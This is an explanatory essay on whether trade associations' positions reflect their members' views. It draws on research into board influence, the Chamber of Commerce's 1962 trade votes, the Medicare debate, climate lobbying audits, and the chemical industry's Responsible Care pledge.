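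Trade associations' tax filings reveal little about who funds them. Since May 2020, associations have been able to report the amounts they receive from large contributors without naming the contributors, according to Inside Political Law's *Reporting Donors Names to IRS No Longer Required for Certain Nonprofits* (2020). They must still keep the names in case the IRS examines them. Members get some information about how their money is used. The IRS's *Proxy tax* explains that an association can owe a tax on its nondeductible lobbying and political spending if it does not notify members how much of their dues pays for it. A willing member can show that notice to a researcher.

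After reading all four kinds of record, an outsider may know who could have decided a position but not who did. The simplest way to find out is to ask the association which body approved the position, on what date, in what words, and how many voted against it.

### Whether a seat on the board changes anything

Large firms could hold most of the seats on a board and still follow the wishes of the wider membership. Egerod and colleagues tested whether board members influence an association's behaviour. They checked whether an association became more likely to lobby the federal government after a firm that lobbied, or had lobbied in the past, joined a board that had no such firm. Many associations do not lobby. The researchers found lobbying registrations for only 733 of the 1,695 associations between 1998 and 2019.

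Lobbying might have been rising everywhere, so the researchers used an event study, which compares associations that gained a lobbying firm on their board with others that had not. Suppose 30 per cent of associations in each group lobbied at first, and later 36 per cent of those with a new lobbying firm on the board did, against 33 per cent of the others. The estimated effect would be three percentage points, because the other three would probably have happened anyway. In the more elaborate method they actually used, the researchers took data from associations without a lobbying firm on the board and estimated each association's usual behaviour and the changes common to all of them in each year. They then predicted how often the other associations would have lobbied if no such firm had joined.

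Associations lobbied more after a lobbying firm joined their boards, by a few percentage points. The increase was concentrated among associations with low board turnover and in cases where the new firm was large for its industry. The researchers found no effect when a large firm joined a board with high turnover. They had expected this pattern because a firm that keeps its seat has more time to shape what the association does.

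The result for dues is less certain. Egerod and colleagues expected large firms to have more influence in associations with steeply tiered dues, but their main analysis, which matched associations to lobbying records partly by hand, did not show this. They did find the effect when they used a fully automated program that accepted looser matches. A third version, which also linked directors to private firms and other organisations as well as listed companies, pointed in the same direction but was statistically inconclusive, and it made the finding about turnover less precise. The researchers think the true effect probably lies between the hand-matched and automated results. Until someone establishes which matches are right, steep dues are a reason to look more closely at an association, but only weak evidence that large payers control it.

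The comparison between associations with high and low turnover may also be less clear-cut than it looks. The researchers classed an association as having high turnover if none of the companies they had traced kept a presence on its board over four years. They had traced so few directors that some stable boards may have been put in this group because their long-serving members came from private firms.

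Another possible explanation for the timing is that a company might join a board because it knows the association is about to start lobbying. Egerod and colleagues found no sign that the associations were already diverging before the new firm arrived. This makes the explanation less likely, but an association could still have had a plan that did not yet show up in the data. The study also measured only whether an association lobbied at all, and a large firm could prompt an association to lobby for something every member wanted.

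Barnett's *One Voice, But Whose Voice?* (2013) compared the spending of 148 major American trade associations with profits in their industries. Associations spent more when the four largest firms became less profitable, but their spending had no relationship with the profitability of the industry as a whole. If associations served all their members equally, we would expect a bad year for the whole industry to affect spending at least as much as a bad year for four companies. Barnett concluded that large firms exert control over associations' agendas and may use them for their own ends.

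His result fits Olson's argument that the largest firms often pay for collective action, since those firms would pay for more of it when they have a problem to solve. But spending is only an indirect measure of whose views an association expresses. For example, a new regulation might hurt the largest firms first, but smaller firms might also want the association to fight it. Together, the two studies make it likely that large firms have more influence over when associations act, but they don't show how often the resulting position differs from what most members want.

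### The Roundtable's new membership

In 2017, the Financial Services Roundtable's board changed whom the association spoke for by removing 37 firms. The Roundtable went from more than 80 members to just over 40, and its chairman, Bank of America chief executive Brian Moynihan, reportedly led the move, according to HousingWire's *Tim Pawlenty resigning as CEO of Financial Services Roundtable*. Egerod and colleagues guess that the old system of weighted votes survived until then.

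Officials in Washington could easily have missed what the change meant. The Roundtable had strongly supported the tax overhaul that became law in December 2017, and it also backed efforts to loosen the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American banking law passed after the 2008 financial crisis. A bill to loosen the act was still before the Senate in March 2018, according to Bloomberg's *Two Powerful Wall Street Lobbying Groups Are Merging Into One* (2018). By then the Roundtable had about half as many member firms, and the insurers and asset managers had left.

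The banks had a practical reason for wanting a narrower group. American Banker's *New bank lobbying group excludes Goldman and Morgan Stanley* reported that William Demchak, PNC's chief executive, complained that in the old Roundtable "you couldn't pick anything that was controversial" without angering half the members. Broad associations often stay silent when their members disagree, so a narrower one can take clearer positions, though it represents fewer firms.

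After removing the insurers, the chief executives argued over which banks to admit to the merged association. According to American Banker, which interviewed more than a dozen people involved, the bank chiefs largely handled the negotiation themselves. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase wanted to leave out Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Credit Suisse because they mainly underwrote and traded securities. Some regional bankers wanted them out too, worried that more Wall Street giants would hurt the group's image. People close to the three firms questioned how the group could claim to speak for the industry without them.

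The remaining banks also disagreed about lobbying. Regional banks wanted an active lobbying operation that could make political donations, while Dimon and some other heads of large banks preferred one that focused on research and detailed letters to regulators. Some regional banks talked about dropping out. All 25 banks in the Clearing House Association, the Roundtable's merger partner, had also had seats on its board, but the new association could not give every member one.

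The new organisation eventually described its mission as "advancing the interests of large banks". That was more honest than claiming to represent finance in general, and it gave officials a fair idea of whose views they were hearing. The dispute also shows why a unanimous vote can be weak evidence that an industry agrees. A board that can choose the members may remove the firms on one side of a disagreement before anyone votes.

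### Three votes on a trade bill

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce did put a contested position to its members in 1962, with awkward results. President Kennedy wanted Congress to let him negotiate large tariff cuts. In 1960 the Chamber had adopted a general three-year statement favouring lower trade barriers, but it was unclear whether the statement covered Kennedy's bill. As congressional hearings approached, the board passed an emergency resolution that let the Chamber's representatives support the bill, except for its aid to firms and workers hurt by imports.

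Under the Chamber's rules, an emergency resolution expired at the next annual meeting unless members ratified it. In April, before that meeting, the Chamber's representative told Congress that the organisation strongly supported the bill's principles, and described the opponents among its members as a small minority.

Egerod and colleagues use press reports and congressional records to reconstruct what followed. At the annual meeting in May, about 1,000 delegates argued for two hours over a resolution restating the Chamber's objections to the aid. Delegates who wanted to keep tariffs complained that they could vote on the aid but not on tariff cuts, and others thought the Chamber should stay out of an issue that divided it so deeply. The resolution failed.

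A board member then pointed out that the Chamber would continue to support the bill under its 1960 statement but would lose its authority to oppose the aid, which many members disliked. The outgoing president called a second vote, and the resolution failed again. After more debate the leadership called a third vote, and one delegate protested that it was forcing the measure through a half-filled room. The resolution passed, and the Chamber went on lobbying for the bill, which became the Trade Expansion Act later that year. The Act still included aid for displaced workers. The board had not treated that as a crucial issue, although many ordinary members did.

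The members had a real vote, but the leadership controlled what they voted on and how often, and had already told Congress where the Chamber stood. A delegate could not oppose the whole bill by voting against the resolution, because defeating it would have left the Chamber supporting the bill without its main reservation. The two defeats make the April testimony about a small minority hard to accept, though they do not prove that most members opposed lower tariffs, since delegates had several reasons to vote no. To judge how firmly the Chamber's members supported the bill, a member of Congress would have needed the wording of the resolution and the count from each vote.

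Under different rules, the Chamber might have had no position, either because the 1960 statement had expired after one year or because the leadership could not reopen a defeated motion. The National Association of Manufacturers, its usual ally, took no position. Egerod and colleagues think the lack of a Chamber position could have changed the Act or even prevented it, though they acknowledge that they are speculating.

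### Expertise and the freedom to leave

Large firms may lead associations partly because they know more. A company with its own lawyers, economists and lobbyists will often understand a bill before a small manufacturer has heard of it, and the smaller firm may be happy to follow its advice. The event study cannot distinguish this from control, because the data look the same whether a new board member explains a proposed rule and everyone agrees to fight it, or that member forces the others to oppose it.

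Leaders of large firms may also take a broader view than the members do. In the 1950s, ultraconservative owners of smaller companies strongly influenced the National Association of Manufacturers, and several of its presidents were connected with the John Birch Society, a far-right group that described the civil rights movement as a communist plot. The association was losing 12 to 13 per cent of its members a year, mostly because of mergers and cost-cutting, and it needed large companies that could pay higher dues. It rewrote its bylaws, and by 1964 executives from companies such as General Electric and US Steel had replaced the ultraconservatives on its executive committee. The association then held seminars teaching thousands of businessmen how to comply with the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and urging them to hire black workers. Egerod and colleagues, who draw on a history by Jennifer Delton,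 note that most members were still smaller manufacturers with strongly conservative views.

This is a good argument for letting large firms lead, but what they say may not be what the membership thinks, even when it is better advice than the members would give. An official who heard the association's speakers in 1964 and concluded that American manufacturers were eager to integrate their factories would have been badly mistaken.

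Small members can also leave an association that ignores them, and a board that wants to speak for a whole industry has reason to keep them. Egerod and colleagues therefore doubt that complete control by a few insiders is common. The risk of losing members probably restrains many boards, but less so when members stay for services they cannot easily get elsewhere, such as market information. In 6 per cent of the associations in the sample, nobody outside the board could vote, so some firms evidently join without expecting any say. When dissatisfied firms with a vote leave, the next ballot will show more agreement than before.

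## How to compare a coalition's position with what its members want

Judging how well a coalition's position matches its members' wishes requires comparing the two directly, regardless of who decided the position. The two can differ for innocent reasons, since an association has to combine conflicting wishes. But some firms also like their association to take positions they would not take themselves, and both firms and associations sometimes misstate what they want in order to get a better bargain.

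### Five firms and one rule

Suppose a government is planning a safety rule, and five firms each have a preferred strictness on a scale from 0 (no rule) to 10. They want 1, 3, 5, 8 and 9. The firm that wants 1 pays 10 units of dues to the firms' association, and the others pay 1 each. The association could reach at least three different positions:

| How the association decides | Position | Average gap, counting firms equally | Average gap, weighted by dues |
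|---|---|---|---|
| Any firm can block a rule stricter than it wants | 1 | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Majority vote, one vote each | 5 | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| Average weighted by dues | 2.5 | 3.3 | 2.1 |

If each firm has a veto, the least willing firm sets the position, at 1. If every firm prefers positions closer to its own, a majority vote leads to the median, 5, because three firms prefer 5 to anything lower and three prefer it to anything higher. The weighted average counts the largest payer's wish ten times, which gives (10 × 1 + 3 + 5 + 8 + 9) ÷ 14 = 2.5, a weaker rule than four of the five firms want.

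The last two columns show the average distance between the association's position and what each firm wants. If firms count equally, the median matches best. If they are weighted by dues, the veto position of 1 matches best, because the largest payer gets exactly what it wants. As with coverage, the choice of unit can change the result.

Even the median is 2.6 points away from the average firm, so a poor match may only mean that the industry is divided. An official who hears "1" could easily conclude that the whole industry opposes regulation, even though three of the five firms want a rule of at least 5. The figure is still useful if the association explains that 1 is the most that every member will accept.

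Associations seldom use a formula to set their positions. Toenshoff (2025), in *Collective irresponsibility*, draws on interviews with association representatives and treats the usual position as an average of members' views, weighted by the time and effort each member spends on influencing the association. A firm that cares a lot about a rule can therefore pull the position towards its own view without paying higher dues.

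### Industries that divide over trade

*Political Cleavages within Industry* (Kim, 2017) found that much of the variation in American tariffs is within industries. For example, leather shoes might carry a 20 per cent tariff and canvas shoes 2 per cent. Much of the older research on trade policy had assumed that an industry wants one thing, such as a higher tariff on competing imports.

Kim's *Web Appendix to Political Cleavages within Industry* (2016) reports that 79 per cent of the variance in 2008 was within the broad two-digit product groups of the international customs code. With the much narrower six-digit groups, the share within groups was still 62 per cent, up from 31 per cent in 1989.

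Kim's explanation is that many firms now sell distinctive products. An exporter of a specialised machine gains a lot when a foreign country cuts its tariff on that machine and shares little of the gain with rivals, so it has good reason to lobby alone for freer trade. Its less productive competitors may still want protection. In Kim's data on American firms, more productive firms were more likely to lobby, and the link was stronger for makers of distinctive products.

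Tariffs are only indirect evidence of disagreement, however. Kim notes that tariff variation within industries jumped after the Uruguay Round of trade talks partly because negotiators added tariff lines and brought in all agricultural and textile products. The lobbying data are more persuasive, and *The Breakdown of Industrial Opposition to Trade* (2017) supports them. It examines industry attitudes to 15 American trade agreements and describes pro-trade firms "breaking out" of their industries to support the agreements on their own.

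Not every industry splits like this. Bombardini and Trebbi (2009), in *Competition and Political Organization*, added up what firms and associations in each American industry spent on lobbying about trade between 1999 and 2001. Most industries lobbied mainly through one channel, either individual firms or associations. Individual firms accounted for more than 90 per cent of the spending in roughly 40 to 55 per cent of industries, depending on the sample, and associations did in 15 to 20 per cent.

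Associations did more of the lobbying in industries with interchangeable products and many competing producers. This is surprising because Olson's argument about free-riding suggests that such firms would find it hardest to work together. Bombardini and Trebbi explain it by what a firm could gain from lobbying alone. Suppose one maker of plain steel bars won a tariff on imports of its own type of bar. It could hardly raise its price, because customers would switch to a nearly identical bar from a domestic rival. It would do better with a tariff on every type of bar, but it would need its rivals' help to win one. A maker of distinctive products can lobby without its rivals, because a tariff on its own product is enough to let it raise its price.

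Free-riding persisted, since industries with interchangeable products also spent less on trade lobbying overall. But industries that lobbied together got more protection than those whose firms mostly lobbied alone.

An association of steel-bar makers is more likely to accurately describe what its members want on tariffs than an association of firms with specialised products. When individual firms spend most of an industry's lobbying money, reading what those firms say is useful before relying on the association. Spending figures can't show that the firms disagree, because twenty firms may each be asking for the same thing.

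### Letting the association take the blame

In 2020 the European Union began debating stricter limits on pollution from car exhausts. Volkswagen opposed them through two associations, one European and one German, and made no public statement of its own. It could have lobbied alone, since it had more than twice as many lobbyists in Brussels as the parts maker Bosch, which submitted its own comments and met policymakers. A year later, when the EU consulted on phasing out combustion engines, Volkswagen had ambitious plans for electric cars and supported strict carbon dioxide targets in its own name.

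Christina Toenshoff, a political scientist at Leiden University, argues that the difference came from attributability, meaning how easily outsiders can connect a position with a particular firm. Volkswagen sells to the public and had already been caught cheating on diesel emissions tests, so openly opposing cleaner air would have hurt the company. Bosch belongs to a foundation and the Bosch family, and its car-parts business does not sell directly to retail customers.

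When a firm takes an unpopular position through an association, outsiders can't easily tell which members wanted it. Even if they blame every member equally, no firm loses customers to a rival in the same association. An association doesn't help a firm that wants credit for a popular position, so the firm will tend to announce that position itself. If Toenshoff is right, associations should systematically look more hostile to popular rules than their members do.

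Toenshoff tested this with scores from InfluenceMap, a non-profit organisation that rates the climate lobbying of more than 450 large companies and their associations. A score of 100 means full agreement with the goals of the Paris climate agreement, and 0 means none. About 38 per cent of the companies sold recognisable products to consumers who could switch to a competitor. Relative to their associations, these companies scored more than 7 points higher than the rest did. The difference was still about 5 points when Toenshoff compared companies in the same sector.

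When a company and its associations took positions on the same climate topic, the company's was greener in an estimated 72 per cent of cases if it sold to consumers and 63 per cent if it did not. Consumer-facing firms were also more selective about when to keep quiet. This table gives the estimated chance that a firm said nothing on a topic while its associations lobbied, with association positions scored from −2 (strongly against climate policy) to 2 (strongly in favour):

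| Associations' position | Firms that sell to consumers | Other firms |
|---|---|---|
| Against (−1.5) | 33.5% silent | 26% silent |
| In favour (1.5) | 4% silent | 10.5% silent |

To see whether firms have reason to worry, Toenshoff ran a survey experiment with 3,638 people in Germany, the Netherlands, France and Italy. Everyone read that airlines produce a lot of carbon dioxide and that governments were considering policies to limit it. Some also read that one airline had lobbied against those policies, that another had lobbied for them, that the airlines' association had lobbied against them, or some combination of these. Participants then chose between flights on the two airlines, some at equal prices and some with the greener airline costing €4, €8 or €30 more. In other questions, they could choose a train.

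People who read about the first airline's opposition were 28 percentage points more likely to choose its greener rival than people who read nothing about lobbying. Reading only about the association's opposition did not change which airline people chose or make them more likely to choose the train. They did rate both airlines' flights as less attractive, so they blamed the whole industry a little.

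Participants made these imaginary bookings right after reading about lobbying, and Toenshoff expects much smaller effects in real life. But this bias helps the argument when comparing firms with associations, because people who won't give up flying in an imaginary purchase, where they lose nothing by it, are unlikely to do so with real tickets.

The InfluenceMap figures are harder to interpret because a gap between a company's position and its association's does not show which of them is misleading the public. Firms with unpopular views may be hiding behind their associations, while greener members are outvoted or stay out of the debate. But the figures would look much the same if consumer-facing companies exaggerated their support for climate policy in public and let their associations ask for what they really wanted.

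### What manufacturers wanted from Medicare

Two political scientists have argued for years over whether American business supported Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people that became law in July 1965. They still disagree, even though they have letters, minutes, testimony and an opinion survey as evidence.

*The "Problem of Preferences"* (Broockman, 2012) follows the National Association of Manufacturers and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce through the years before the law passed. Both opposed any such programme until the elections of November 1964. That September, the manufacturers' association was still telling its field staff to have businesses contact every member of the House. After the Democrats won by a landslide, the association met leaders of several large companies later that November and told them only two members of the House committee handling the bill could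 be relied on to oppose it.

The association now urged its members to back a rival plan from John Byrnes, a Republican congressman, for voluntary insurance separate from Social Security. In February 1965 its supervisor of employee benefits, M. E. Feary, wrote to Byrnes listing five features of his plan that industry could strongly support. Peter Swenson, a political scientist at Yale, cited this letter in 2006 as a sign that business interests had shifted in favour of public insurance.

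Broockman thinks Swenson misread it. Each of the five features was better for manufacturers than the government's plan, but Feary did not compare Byrnes's plan with having no programme at all. Broockman compares this to a patient who writes to a dentist asking for a less painful root canal; the letter doesn't show that the patient would enjoy one. On the scale used earlier, a firm that wants a rule of 1 may sincerely campaign for 4 once it believes that 8 is about to pass.

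The bias can also run the other way. Broockman points out that a group may oppose a bill it would be happy to see passed because it hopes for further concessions, or may express support to get into the negotiations. An official who always assumes that industry secretly dislikes regulation will therefore make mistakes too.

Swenson (2018), in *Misrepresented Interests*, replied that scholars had assumed that associations' official positions showed what businesses thought. He found deep divisions within business and a great deal of support for public health insurance among large companies. He cited the insurance's economic effects on those companies as evidence that their support was genuine. The historian Christy Ford Chapin (2019) called the article "a welcome correction" and agreed that associations often took stands against reform without strong support from their members.

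Much of the later argument was about small pieces of evidence. The manufacturers' association surveyed its members in January 1965, and Broockman first described them as almost unanimously against Medicare. But the association had reported that 36 per cent were opposed and had given no figure for those in favour. Broockman argued that the association would hardly have described 36 per cent opposition as strong if the other 64 per cent had been supporters. Swenson (2019), in *Health Care Business and Historiographical Exchange*, suggested that the association may have withheld an awkward number, and that up to a third of businesspeople may have favoured the programme.

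Swenson also cited a joint statement to Congress by 37 state manufacturers' associations, which contained no objection to the central features of Medicare. Broockman (2019), in *Ascertaining Business's Interests and Political Preferences*, answered that one of those associations, the Illinois Manufacturers' Association, had called Medicare "socialistic legislation" the year before. Swenson and Broockman also disagreed about how much a "maybe" mattered in Byrnes's recollection of what big companies had told him.

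Broockman has the better case about the association itself. Its records show that it changed tactics because it expected to lose, and that it kept telling members to resist. Swenson's doubts about the members are reasonable, because if a survey reports only that 36 per cent were against, support could be anywhere from zero to 64 per cent. The association was also a poor guide to the views of manufacturers in general at the time, because ultraconservative owners of smaller companies had recently been influential in it.

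Broockman and Swenson each propose a method that is useful for checking a present-day coalition. Broockman recommends tracing how a group's stated position changes with its circumstances. If the group supports a bill only after the bill is certain to pass, or tells members one thing and legislators another, its support is probably tactical. Swenson looks at how a policy would affect a firm's costs. A company that already pays for its retired workers' health care has a clear reason to want the government to cover some of the cost, so there is little reason to treat its support as a trick.

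An anonymous survey avoids some of these difficulties, because a firm that answers privately has less reason to bargain or to worry about customers. In a poll leaked in 2016, LuntzGlobal asked business executives about workplace policies on behalf of the Council of State Chambers. According to a press release from the National Partnership for Women & Families, an advocacy group, 80 per cent of the executives supported raising the minimum wage and 8 per cent opposed it. State chambers and the U.S. Chamber were fighting such increases.

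The result doesn't measure the views of the U.S. Chamber's members. The investigative website ExposedbyCMD reported that only 16 per cent of the 1,000 people interviewed belonged to the U.S. Chamber, compared with 46 per cent who belonged to a local chamber and 28 per cent to a state one. An executive could also favour a small increase but oppose a particular bill. A survey meant to test an association's position should sample its members and ask about the bill in the words the association used.

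### How a climate audit works

Climate policy is where outsiders have done the most to compare associations with their members, largely because investors and campaigners want to know whether companies pay for lobbying that contradicts their public promises. The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect what the association and its members have each said, with dates.
2. Score both on the same scale, topic by topic.
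3. Report the gaps, and separate real disagreements from cases in which one side said nothing.
4. Check whether a member that disagrees objects publicly, tries to change the association's position, or leaves.

An early attempt looked only at the associations. The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), an American advocacy group, rated 14 trade and business associations that were especially active on climate policy. Its researchers interviewed staff and read websites, testimony and comments on proposed rules. They then assessed whether each association accepted basic climate science, supported clear and substantial emissions cuts, and had endorsed a specific policy.

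UCS's *Assessing Trade and Business Groups' Positions on Climate Change* (2013) reported that five of the 14 groups did not accept climate science, including the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the National Association of Manufacturers. Only four clearly supported action, and only three of those, the associations for electric utilities, wind power and solar power, had endorsed a policy.

A low score on this scale is not evidence that an association disagrees with its members. The American Coal Council was among the five, but its members may have fully agreed with it. To find out whether members agreed, UCS worked with CDP, a non-profit that sends companies an annual climate questionnaire on behalf of investors. From 2013, CDP used the questionnaire to ask companies whether they belonged to trade associations and whether they shared those associations' climate positions.

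UCS's *Tricks of the Trade* (2014) reports that fifteen companies that responded said they had seats on the board of the National Association of Manufacturers. Nine of them described their own climate position as "mixed" or "inconsistent" compared with the association's. That even companies on the board were unwilling to endorse the association's position is good reason to doubt that it spoke for all its members.

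The nine companies may not be typical, though. More than half of the companies that received the questionnaire did not take part, and most of those on the published boards of four large associations did not mention their seats. The companies that answered knew that investors concerned about climate change would read their answers, so they had a reason to distance themselves from an unpopular association. "Mixed" could also mean anything from a quibble about wording to near-total disagreement.

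InfluenceMap's newer system covers both sides and draws on more kinds of evidence. Its analysts read company websites, interviews with chief executives, responses to government consultations, press reports and documents obtained through freedom of information requests. They score each position from −2 to 2 and combine the results into the overall score out of 100. They also give each company a combined score for the associations it belongs to, with more weight on those where it sits on the board than on those where it is only an associate member. In February 2025 the companies' own scores ranged from 15, for the Australian energy provider Sunset Power International, to 89, for the software company Adobe.

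The overall score averages only the positions that analysts found, so a company and its association can score differently without having disagreed. Suppose both score 1 on renewable energy, and the association scores −2 on a carbon tax that the company has said nothing about. The company's average is 1 and the association's is −0.5, although they agree on the only topic both have addressed. The company may be letting the association oppose the tax on its behalf, or it may not care about the tax. An audit that reports only the two averages would wrongly suggest a public dispute.

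Scoring also depends on judgement. One analyst might give a company credit for supporting a carbon tax "in principle", while another might treat the phrase as a polite refusal. Analysts who average scores must also decide how much more a board seat should count than an ordinary membership. Toenshoff could not work out from public information exactly how InfluenceMap turns board seats and memberships into scores, and used simple averages for the more detailed analysis. These are good reasons to ignore a gap of two or three points, but they matter much less when a company has endorsed a law and its association has campaigned to stop it. Auditors can make their judgements easier to check by publishing the statement behind each score and having two people score it separately.

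Statements that were insincere from the start are harder to deal with. Private documents help, since a company writing to a ministry has less reason to try to impress customers, but the Feary letter shows that private correspondence can be tactical too. It is therefore sensible for an audit to claim only that an association and a member have taken different positions in public. That is often enough to stop an official from treating the association's position as unanimous. Finding out what the member wants takes evidence about its costs and spending, and about how it behaves when the political situation changes.

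### Objecting, reforming or leaving

UCS advised companies that disagree with an association to say so publicly, try to change its position, and leave if they can't resolve the disagreement. Objecting publicly takes the least effort and is immediately useful to officials. In 2024 Europe's main airline association asked the EU to weaken its monitoring of aviation's non-CO2 effects on the climate, while two of its members, Ryanair and easyJet, argued for comprehensive monitoring. Anyone who read all three submissions could see that the association did not speak for every member.

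Working from inside is harder to verify, because investors can't check a company's claim that it is arguing for change in private. Toenshoff adds that a firm gets little public credit for such efforts, which gives it less reason to make them. Many of the companies that answered CDP's questionnaire, especially the smaller ones, did not think they could influence their associations' climate positions. An auditor can ask a company what change it requested, when, and whether the association's position has moved since.

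The best-known departures over climate policy came in 2009, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was fighting a bill in Congress to limit greenhouse gas emissions. The utilities PG&E, PNM Resources and Exelon announced they were leaving, and so did Apple. Nike gave up its board seat but remained a member, saying it would press for change from inside.

The departures made the disagreement obvious but did not change the Chamber's policy in the next few years. It continued to oppose the climate bill, which died in the Senate in 2010, and in 2013 UCS still listed it among the associations that did not accept climate science. The Chamber did not support a market-based approach to cutting emissions until January 2021. By then many more of its members had climate targets, and Democrats were about to control both the White House and Congress. As with Medicare, it is hard to tell how much of the change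 reflected members' wishes and how much was preparation for laws that looked likely to pass.

The five-firm example shows why a few resignations may achieve so little. If the firms that want 8 and 9 leave, the association loses only 2 of its 14 units of dues. The median falls from 5 to 3 and the average weighted by dues falls from 2.5 to 1.5, so the association becomes more hostile to the rule those firms wanted. If the firm that wants 1 leaves instead, the weighted average rises to 6.25, but the association loses more than two-thirds of its income, which makes that firm's threat to leave much more serious. When firms that favour regulation resign, the members who disagreed with them remain, although the resignations can still hurt the association's reputation, especially if the firms are as famous as Apple.

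Most companies that disagree with an association stay, and they may have good reasons. A manufacturer might estimate that it gains $4 million a year from the association's work on tax and loses $1 million a year from its climate lobbying. Resigning would leave the manufacturer $3 million a year worse off unless it could get the same help with tax elsewhere. If 60 of an association's 100 members made the same calculation, the association could hold a climate position that most of its members disliked without losing any of them.

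An official deciding on a climate bill cannot tell from companies' membership in an association how many of them want that bill to fail. Members accept a package of positions, so some people conclude that comparing single positions is unfair. The package is a reasonable defence of a company's decision to remain, but it does not help the official. The official can ask the association which issues its members rank highest, and ask the larger members whether they would object if the government ignored the association on that bill.

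## Whether firms keep joint pledges that carry no penalty

If nobody can fine or expel a firm for breaking a joint pledge, the firm's only risk is how outsiders will react if they find out. The American chemical industry provides unusually good evidence of how firms behave in that position. Its plants have had to report toxic emissions to the government since 1987, so researchers can check the industry's promises against those reports.

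### When keeping a pledge pays

A firm that cares only about money will keep a pledge if

c < q × L

where c is the cost of keeping it, q is the chance that outsiders expose a firm that breaks it, and L is what the firm would lose if exposed, such as customers or a fight against a stricter law.

Suppose keeping a pledge costs a firm $10 million (c), and being caught breaking it would lose the firm $40 million (L). If the chance of being caught (q) is 0.2, the expected loss from breaking the pledge is 0.2 × 40 = $8 million. That is less than the cost of keeping it, so the firm breaks it. If q is 0.3, the expected loss is $12 million and the firm keeps it. The threshold is q = 0.25, so a small improvement in outsiders' ability to spot a breach can change the firm's decision. Vague wording lowers q, because nobody can show that a firm has broken a promise that could mean almost anything.

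An association can change these numbers without fining anyone. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, describe several ways scholars expect this to happen. Members can teach each other cheaper methods, which lowers c. Chief executives can embarrass a firm that lags behind at a private meeting, which raises L. Managers may also come to believe the promised conduct is right, and then keep the pledge even when doing so isn't profitable.

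The formula leaves out the benefit of signing because a firm gets it whether or not it keeps the pledge, but that benefit does affect who signs. Suppose two firms each have a q of 0.2 and an L of $40 million. One has a poor safety record and badly needs the good publicity. The other has a good record, has already done half of what the pledge requires, and gains little from signing because it isn't under suspicion.

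| Firm (figures in $ million) | Benefit of signing | Cost of keeping the pledge | Net result: sign and keep | Net result: sign and break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor record | 12 | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| Good record | 3 | 5 | −2 | −5 |

The firm with the poor record does best by signing the pledge and breaking it. The firm with the good record would have kept the pledge, but it does better by not signing. Economists call it adverse selection when an offer attracts the people or firms that are worst for whoever makes it. The problem is worse when outsiders can't tell signatories apart, because signing then makes a firm with a poor record look like the others. If q were 0.3, the firm with the poor record would net $2 million from keeping the pledge and nothing from breaking it, so it would sign and comply.

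### One firm's accident and everyone's reputation

In December 1984, gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. The reputations of American chemical companies that had nothing to do with the plant suffered too. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. Industry polls found that people did not distinguish between chemical companies unless they lived within a few miles of a plant.

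Firms can free-ride on efforts to protect a shared reputation, just as they can on lobbying. Suppose that exposing one firm's bad conduct would cost the whole industry $400 million, including $40 million for the firm itself. If the chance of exposure, q, is 0.2, the industry's expected loss is $80 million, far more than the $10 million it would cost the firm to behave well. But the firm counts only its own expected loss of $8 million, so it doesn't spend the $10 million. Its competitors, who bear the rest of the expected loss, would make it comply if they could.

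This gives trade associations a job besides lobbying. Andrew Tucker has described them as guardians of their industry's reputation. Nash examined American trade associations' environmental codes and found that associations had imposed them only in industries that the public and government saw as unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking self-control.

Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, used share prices to measure how much chemical companies suffered from each other's accidents. They studied 735 firms with chemical operations and 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000, excluding Bhopal. For each accident, they estimated how far the other firms' share prices departed from their expected level over five days. An average accident cost other firms in the same line of business about 0.3 per cent of their market value before Bhopal, and about 1.1 per cent in the five years after it. The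 firm responsible for an accident lost not much more, an average of 1.4 per cent across all the accidents studied.

The effect became negligible after 1989, when the industry's association introduced a safety and environmental programme called Responsible Care. Barnett and King found that the time since the Bhopal disaster did not explain the change, which suggests that investors had not simply forgotten it. The effect shrank because accidents at member firms now did less damage to other firms. Non-members benefited as much as members, so a firm could get this protection without joining.

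These results show that the programme probably helped the industry's reputation, but not that members became safer or cleaner. Member companies gave thousands of plant tours, and the association spent millions of dollars on advertising. If that was enough to reassure investors, the industry could have recovered its reputation without its members keeping their promises.

### What the chemical companies promised

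The association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association and now the American Chemistry Council, made Responsible Care a condition of membership. Its roughly 180 members produced most of the industry's output. They accepted ten guiding principles, such as making health, safety and the environment a priority in planning, and six codes covering:

- community awareness and emergency response
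- pollution prevention
- process safety
- employee health and safety
- distribution
- product stewardship, which includes working with suppliers and customers

The codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. For example, the pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying how much. King and Lenox point out that a company could meet this requirement by using less paper in its offices.

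Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. Nobody outside the company had to check the report, whereas nuclear operators inspect one another's plants. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association's stated policy was to expel any company that persistently acted against the programme, but it had not expelled anyone for this by the time King and Lenox wrote.

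In the formula, q was low because companies had not been given individual targets. Outsiders could look up a plant's emissions, but they could hardly accuse its owner of missing a target.

### Whether members polluted less

King and Lenox (2000) followed 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the firms were members in 1990, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants. The researchers weighted each plant's emissions by toxicity, so a pound of a chemical with a one-pound threshold for reporting spills counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of one with a 5,000-pound threshold. They compared each plant with others of similar size in the same part of the industry.

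Dirtier firms were more likely to be members, as adverse selection predicts. But larger firms, firms that concentrated on chemicals and firms whose names business students recognised were also more likely to be members. Those firms had more to lose from the industry's bad reputation, so some probably joined because they wanted the programme to work. King and Lenox found no sign that dirty firms were rushing to join or that clean ones were leaving after 1990.

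Members then improved more slowly than non-members, by about 0.11 standard deviations a year, which is small compared with how much firms' yearly progress varied. The gap looks more serious when compared with the years before the programme. After 1990, non-members' emissions improved about 11 percentage points a year faster than before, while members' improved less than 2 points faster. The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, so the association could truthfully have pointed to a large reduction even though its members had not led it.

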